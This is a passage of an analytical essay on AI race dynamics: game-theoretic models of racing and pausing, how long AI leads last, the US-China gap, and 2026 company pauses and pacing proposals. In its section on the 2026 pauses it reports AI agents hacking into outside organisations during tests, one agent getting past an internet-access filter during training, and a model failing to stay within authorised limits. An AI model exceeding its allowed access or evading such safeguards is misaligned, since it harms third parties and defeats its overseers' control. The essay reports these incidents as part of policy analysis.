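Another omission is that one team's safety research may help the others, which Grace includes in a second model. In it, a player whose rival puts everything into speed can either race too, with a 50 per cent chance of winning, or work only on safety, with no chance of winning. Half of the player's safety work also benefits the rival. In her example, AI built without any safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is also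 a little more likely than the player to make bad use of AI that works. The player does best to work only on safety, though most people would probably expect racing to be the right choice. If both raced, whoever won would have an unsafe system. If the player works on safety instead, the rival's system is half as safe as it could be, which is worth more to the player than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one.

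The answer would change if the rival ignored the research, but the example still counts against the view that a safety-minded developer facing a reckless rival obviously has to race.

### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a worse potential catastrophe won't make developers more cautious if it would hit everyone equally.

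Suppose two countries can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability p the system is safe, and the country that deploys first takes the whole prize, V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country C. Deploying first is worth

pV − I − (1 − p)C

to a country, and letting its rival deploy first is worth

−(1 − p)C

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when the country compares them. The country should go first if pV is more than I, however large C is.

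For example, if p is one half, I is 1 and C is 10, each country deploys if the prize is worth more than 2, but the winner can expect to gain only if it is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because countries in it rush to deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off. If C rises to 100, the region stretches from 2 to 102. In the model, a worse catastrophe therefore widens the region without deterring any country from deploying.

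Tan also shows what happens when a country thinks that it is more careful than its rival. Let p be the chance that its own system is safe and p′ the chance that the rival's is. Going first then has an extra advantage of

(p − p′)C

which Tan calls the saviour premium. If C is 100 and a country believes its own system is 60 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 50 per cent, the premium is 10. The people who fear AI most will therefore be the keenest to build it first, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. For the same reason, a small AI disaster that convinced everyone of the danger might speed up the race.

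Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion. After Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier, they asked when companies that care only about profit would do so voluntarily. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a pause to full speed. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a constant fraction g of full speed. If the more capable company gets ahead of this safety threshold, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both companies' profits forever.

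A company's profits grow at a rate of α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate of β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time if the companies race:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. The extra growth from racing is worth more than the risk, even when both do it.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never did.
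- Between these values, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, these limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at much lower levels of risk. This is because slowing down requires less sacrifice when safety research is nearly keeping up.

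When restraint works, the leader stops at or somewhat above the safety threshold, and its rival continues at full speed until it catches up. They then advance together as safety allows. This is what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", except that the leader does it to protect its profits. But if AI is already far too capable for the available safety knowledge, the leader never stops, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing too much growth while the danger continued. A lead is therefore most likely to improve safety if the leader starts slowing down early.

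In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do afterwards. In one example, a leader that slows down and then ends up racing again earns about 1.5 per cent less than one that races from the start. That small loss is enough to make it race, though both companies would earn more if they trusted each other to keep to a safe pace.

### Why the two models disagree

Tan assumes that if one side holds back, its rival deploys immediately, at the same risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's pause reduces the danger while the follower is behind, and the follower may also choose to slow down when it catches up.

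Grace's first game contains both results. If the other player will build anyway, you face the same risk of disaster whatever you do, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect your choice. That is why the 90 per cent figure didn't change when the loss went up tenfold. If the other player will hold back, you create the danger by building, so a bigger disaster gives you more reason not to. Tan's result therefore depends on the premise that somebody else will build anyway.

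Tan defends the premise by saying the race has already begun, so each side should take the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed the first mover's gain. He thinks that model describes countries that haven't yet started to race. But countries that are racing can still change their speed, and a rival's current speed doesn't show how it would respond to an offer to slow down.

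The cancellation also fails if holding back gains time for safety work. Suppose C is 100, the prize is 10, deployment costs 1, and AGI deployed today is 50 per cent likely to be safe. Going first is then worth 4 more than letting a rival deploy today. But if the rival would take a few more months to deploy, and the delay would raise the chance of a safe system to 55 per cent, waiting would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 5, so the country should wait even though it would lose the race.

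Losing also means different things in the two models. In Tan's basic case, the loser gets nothing and nobody can take back a deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can change speed at any time, and the one behind keeps making money. This is closer to the AI industry today, where several companies release a new model every few months and the second-best still finds customers. Tan's assumptions are closer to a final stage in which one system gives its owner control of everything. Nobody knows whether there will be such a stage, but people who expect one have more reason to worry about Tan's result.

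Neither model is reassuring if the players underestimate the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies know how large the hazard is, but real companies disagree about it. Two companies that believed the hazard was low would race as the model predicts, even if they were wrong.

Tan does think a lead can help if the leader is sure of it. If inspections show that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader no longer has to fear coming second and can weigh the possible catastrophe properly. But the same inspections might show the follower that it is about to lose everything, and it might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore wants developers to share the prize. In the example with a C of 10, the loser would have to receive about 45 per cent of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. Tan also proposes that developers put up a large deposit, which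 they would forfeit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If a company can keep its newest AI secret until release, it can race for a while before its rival notices, and by then it has a lead that the rival can't take away. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay between building and release is short enough. With α, β and g from the first example and the discount rate of 3 from Fudenberg and Koh's examples, reducing a constant hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest delay at which restraint lasts to about a seventh. They suggest that outside evaluators embedded in each company could help by reporting on progress before release.

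Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about openness because the teams in their model choose once and can't react to what they learn. Knowing that the race is close then only makes cutting corners more tempting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond if a rival breaks its word, and knowing that they will be caught gives both a reason to keep it. Openness is therefore more likely to reduce the danger if the companies have an understanding to protect, and could increase it if they are simply racing.

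### What a lead does to a pause

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses loses some speed but would cause no catastrophe if it still won. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race.

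If both states make the same choice, a larger lead makes the front-runner more likely to win. The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and capability mostly decides who wins. It shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before each state would prefer to pause.

| Front-runner's chance of winning if both choose alike | 50% | 73% | 88% |
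|---|---|---|---|
| Front-runner pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | Always |
| Follower pauses if the front-runner pauses | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Front-runner pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

A lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. But the lead makes the follower less willing, because racing is its best chance of catching up. With no lead, both states could agree to pause if a catastrophe were 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the front-runner has an 88 per cent chance of winning, the follower would join a pause only if a catastrophe were 3.6 times as bad.

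At that point a large lead can still help without an agreement. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the front-runner with the 88 per cent chance pauses and the follower races. The follower then wins about 38 per cent of the time, so the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6 per cent, well below the 15 per cent if both race. But pausing more than triples the front-runner's chance of losing, which a real government might not accept.

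Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more willing to pause if the winner's advantage is smaller, and note that a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager has the same result. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes states more willing to pause, since cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. In an even race, doubling this uncertainty halves the level at which both states could agree to pause, from 1.6 to 0.8.

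The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In its model, pausing is unusually attractive because a state that pauses removes all the risk from its own AI and may still win. A real moratorium would probably improve safety less and have greater drawbacks. The authors argue that fear of losing control is growing among researchers, voters and governments, citing opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. But heads of government would have to order a pause, and President Trump's refusal to slow down suggests that he considers the harm from a catastrophe much smaller than the value of winning.

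### One careful company among several

A front-runner that slows down must also consider how several rivals would react. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize while AI advances from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

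In Gan's main example, this takes 18 months if the companies race, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for all three companies would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. The companies go too fast because speeding up improves each one's chance of winning the prize, but each bears only part of the extra danger. If just one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow down only partway, so the risk falls much less than if the rule bound everyone.

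Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition in the model so that the companies would race at that speed. The figures therefore illustrate how the incentives work and are not a forecast. If the race took less than about 13 months, no level of competition in the model would make the companies behave as the scenario assumes.

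Competition to be first causes most of the extra risk from racing in Gan's example. Removing the prize for arriving early, before changing anything else, closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The share falls to 69 per cent if the risk from racing is 25 per cent to begin with. Both shares are smaller if the companies are first made to bear the full danger they create. Adding more companies makes each of them race harder.

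Gan also considers a case in which every company publishes all its discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, so they would have no reason to rush and would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some discoveries, and foreign rivals would read what they published. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much from getting ahead.

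In Gan's model, companies hurry because they might gain a lead, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that already has a lead can be careful. Both can be true, because a company that is already far ahead can slow down, while several evenly matched companies that all try to get far ahead so that they can slow down later will race in the meantime.

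## How long do AI leads last, and what have leaders done with them?

A developer that wants to slow down without falling behind needs a lead, and since early 2024 no AI model has led for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than fifty tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none lasted a hundred days.

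Companies can stay ahead for longer than their models do. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was in front for more than six months. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. If it counted only clear improvements, several of the leads would be moderately longer.

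Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by a few months. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months. This method favors open models because it counts a slightly lower score as equal. If an open model has to score higher than the model it is catching up with, the gap is six months. Open models averaged 8 points behind the frontier, which had taken about seven months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

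Outsiders can only score the models that companies let them test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and it gave selected partners access before the public. Epoch lists an early version of the model without a score, so the model at the top of its index that spring may not have been the most capable. Epoch warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Both problems make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

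When two companies both keep secrets, a public index could overstate or understate the lead between them. The company that appears to be second may already have a better model that it hasn't released. A leader deciding whether it can slow down without falling behind needs to know about that model, which a public index doesn't include.

### The gap between the United States and China

Governments care most about the lead over China. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones (range: four to 14 months), according to Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

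The estimates had changed little by November. The writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American companies led by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as the United States tightened its restrictions. About seven months is a reasonable central figure.

Other measures make the race look much closer. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the gap had shrunk to 3 per cent from 15 per cent earlier in 2026. The 3 per cent is the difference in scores on one test, LiveBench, where a DeepSeek model got 81.1 and Anthropic's got 83.4. It is hard to convert a difference in scores into a lead in time. As models approach a test's maximum score, the leader has less room to increase its lead,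 even if the follower would need months to gain the last few points.

A gap in months is more useful to somebody planning a pause, but it measures how long ago American companies had models as good as China's best are today. If American companies paused, China might need more or less time than that to reach their current level.

### What a lead can buy

A front-runner that burns its lead, in Carlsmith's phrase, gains only as much time as the lead has bought it. Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't change this. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and continues at a fraction s of its old speed, while the follower keeps going at full speed. The follower draws level after

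L/(1 − s)

months. At full speed, the leader could have made the same progress in sL/(1 − s) months, so it has gained exactly L months. With a six-month lead and half speed, for example, the follower catches up after a year, and the leader has spent that year on six months' worth of progress. A developer can therefore spread its lead over a longer period, but it can't make the lead any larger, and it can spend it only once.

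Seven weeks is long enough to test a finished model more thoroughly, improve security or fix a known fault. A lead of several months allows more, as Mythos suggests. Anthropic's partners used the model to find and repair flaws in software before its public release, which was a good use of Anthropic's lead and didn't require the company to slow down. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, though the timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused all of the increase. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicts that Chinese models will reach a given American level about six months later. If that applies to Mythos, software companies had roughly half a year to repair their products before an equally good model appeared outside American control.

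Laws and treaties usually take longer than a lead lasts. In June 2026, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Technical safety research may also need more time than a lead provides. Amodei later hoped for an extra year or two, which is longer than any of these estimates of the American lead over China.

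Safety researchers may get more done in each month of a lead. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of their work, though he stresses that the amount of time they have will still matter. The lead may also grow. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that American companies may be extending their lead because they use AI to develop their next models. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that a small early lead will compound into a much larger one, and warn that other countries might then fear for their survival and attack first, or take more risks with their own AI to keep up. A very long lead could therefore create new dangers, even if the leader intended to use it for safety.

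American companies hold the seven-month lead as a group. If one of them stopped for seven months, its American competitors would pass it long before China did. So a company acting alone can usually use up a lead of a few weeks or perhaps months, and only a government could use up the national lead. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because governments exist partly to solve problems that competitors can't solve by themselves. He thinks the law should require a developer whose work might kill everyone to present a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to get a neutral third party's approval before going ahead.

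A company without a lead can still drop out of the race, which for Carlsmith means slowing down or stopping even though it will fall behind. It might do so to reduce the pressure on others slightly, or because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity. It could then spend more of its money on safety research and publish the results. But the companies still in the race would go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

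### How a lead shrinks

A follower can shorten the gap by copying. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which requires only access to that model. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should put it 13 months ahead. Distillation lets China close about half of that gap.

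This estimate depends heavily on the size of the American compute advantage. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth three and a quarter months. Wang puts the American advantage in total computing capacity at only about seven times, which would be worth roughly nine months if the same ratio applied to training. Distillation would then explain two or three months of catching up instead of six.

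Copying is also better for catching up than for overtaking. If all the American companies paused and kept their newest models private, Chinese developers could keep learning from the models already on sale, but they would have to rely on their own research and chips to pass the American frontier. Anyone who expects China to take the lead as soon as the seven months are over assumes that it can advance on its own as fast as it has followed. It might, since by then it would have very capable AI to help with the research, but its past speed in following a leader isn't good evidence that it would.

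Accusations of copying are hard for outsiders to check. American critics have accused Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, of distillation and of training on restricted American chips in other countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. DW asks whether accusations of intellectual property theft could cause tensions to escalate.

Stealing the model itself would be worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived. Even with its spies' help, the Soviet Union had to build mines and reactors for its atomic bomb, but a thief with a copy of an AI model needs only enough chips to run it. A leader that pauses to work on safety while its security is poor may give its rival time to steal the model.

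Chip controls could lengthen the US lead if, as 80,000 Hours argues, China could not keep up without American chips. But it is unclear when the lead would be long enough for the US to use it to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a larger lead how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

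Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the Oxford-founded institute GovAI, thinks anxiety about China now matters more than the measurements. People treat China's ambitions as achievements and its resources as useful capabilities, so China always seems about to win. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down. This criticism applies to anyone who defends a lead as a way to gain time for safety work but won't say how large it must be before they start using it.

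### Anthropic changes its promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once said that the company would pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards for its next models. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

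The change follows from the argument for a careful leader, since a pause could let a less careful company take the lead. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which could help outside experts and legislators limit what every company does. Critics reply that reports leave the decision about whether to stop with a company that would lose a lot of money by stopping.

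Both sides have a point, but the new condition will seldom be met if a "significant" lead means more than a few months. If other companies adopt it too, nobody in an even race would have to pause, however dangerous the next model was, because nobody would have a significant lead. The old pledge would have required a large sacrifice, but it would have applied when a pause was most needed.

### The pauses of 2026

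Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work, for reasons that had little to do with leads. In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a report by the evaluation organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

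OpenAI had another reason to be careful that month. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. So OpenAI lost a few weeks of training at most to the August pauses, and it still launched its flagship soon afterwards. Its rivals kept releasing models in August, including Grok 4.6 from Musk's xAI on the 12th and an experimental model from DeepSeek on the 21st.

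On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (sets of simulated tasks in which a model learns) for several weeks. Anthropic still released new models on 1 and 22 September.

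OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent got past a filter meant to limit its internet access during training and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives this as the trigger, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI stopped the training run, then said it would also pause all other work that involved training, evaluating or running its most capable models with tools. It said it had to be confident in additional safeguards before resuming, and set no date.

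A few days later, OpenAI made the most expensive decision when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's competitors were bringing out new products at the time. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first, on 30 September.

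The training pauses were unplanned responses to incidents, some of which had already harmed outsiders. The treatment of Astra was closer to a planned decision, because OpenAI had defined the critical level before any model reached it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 was too, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had used the model. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had decided beforehand what result would stop a release.

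None of these decisions was a clear case of giving up a lead for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped to repair particular faults, and OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, when it was satisfied with its controls. Both also had selfish reasons to stop, because an AI company whose agents attack other businesses can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. It is encouraging that OpenAI paused without a comfortable lead, because this shows that a company facing competition can still stop for a few weeks when it is frightened of its own models. But the dangers Carlsmith worries about may not produce a small incident first to prompt a pause.

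### The proposal to slow down together

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two training pauses. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, then coordinate how fast they improve their models, and that governments seek cooperation with the rest of the world. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, or Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. On current estimates, they could slow down by about seven months in total.

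The heads of rival companies were more welcoming than one might expect from the inevitability argument. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. But the only commitment Anthropic and OpenAI made was to admit evaluators, which doesn't slow anyone down.

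Trump rejected a slowdown, insisting that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. On 29 September he signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for controls, audits and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Four days earlier, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, neither of which limits what anybody may build.

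The debate had changed little by November. Amodei still rejected a pause, and Wang was urging Americans to settle their fears about AI so the country could extend its lead.

Rendall and colleagues think that the United States is misjudging China, which does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that an American rush could provoke it into doing so. If they are right, American officials are repeating the mistake of those who built missiles to close a gap that did not exist. But Chinese companies are clearly trying to catch up with American models, so the American lead would probably shrink during a pause even if the Chinese government had no crash programme to build superintelligence.

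### Did somebody else press ahead?

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models while it paused, as people who say "someone else will press ahead" would have predicted. But the models released in August and September must have been in preparation for months, so they show only that the other companies didn't stop, not whether they sped up to take advantage of the pause. A pause of a few weeks is also too short for rivals to decide to match it, especially if the company is fixing its own faults and hasn't asked them to join.

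A better test would be a slowdown that the leader announced in advance, with a stated length, an invitation to others to do the same and inspectors to check that everyone complied. Amodei's proposal could lead to such a test, but the replies to it didn't include a timetable. Until somebody tries one, the claim that rivals would refuse is a forecast, and part of the evidence for it comes from companies and officials who don't want to slow down.

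The claim is strongest when a single company makes it, because if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped for good, another American company would probably reach the same level within weeks or a few months. It is weaker when the American government makes it, because the government could slow all of those companies at once. The next competitor would then be about seven months behind and have far fewer chips, and some of its past speed has come from copying the American companies.
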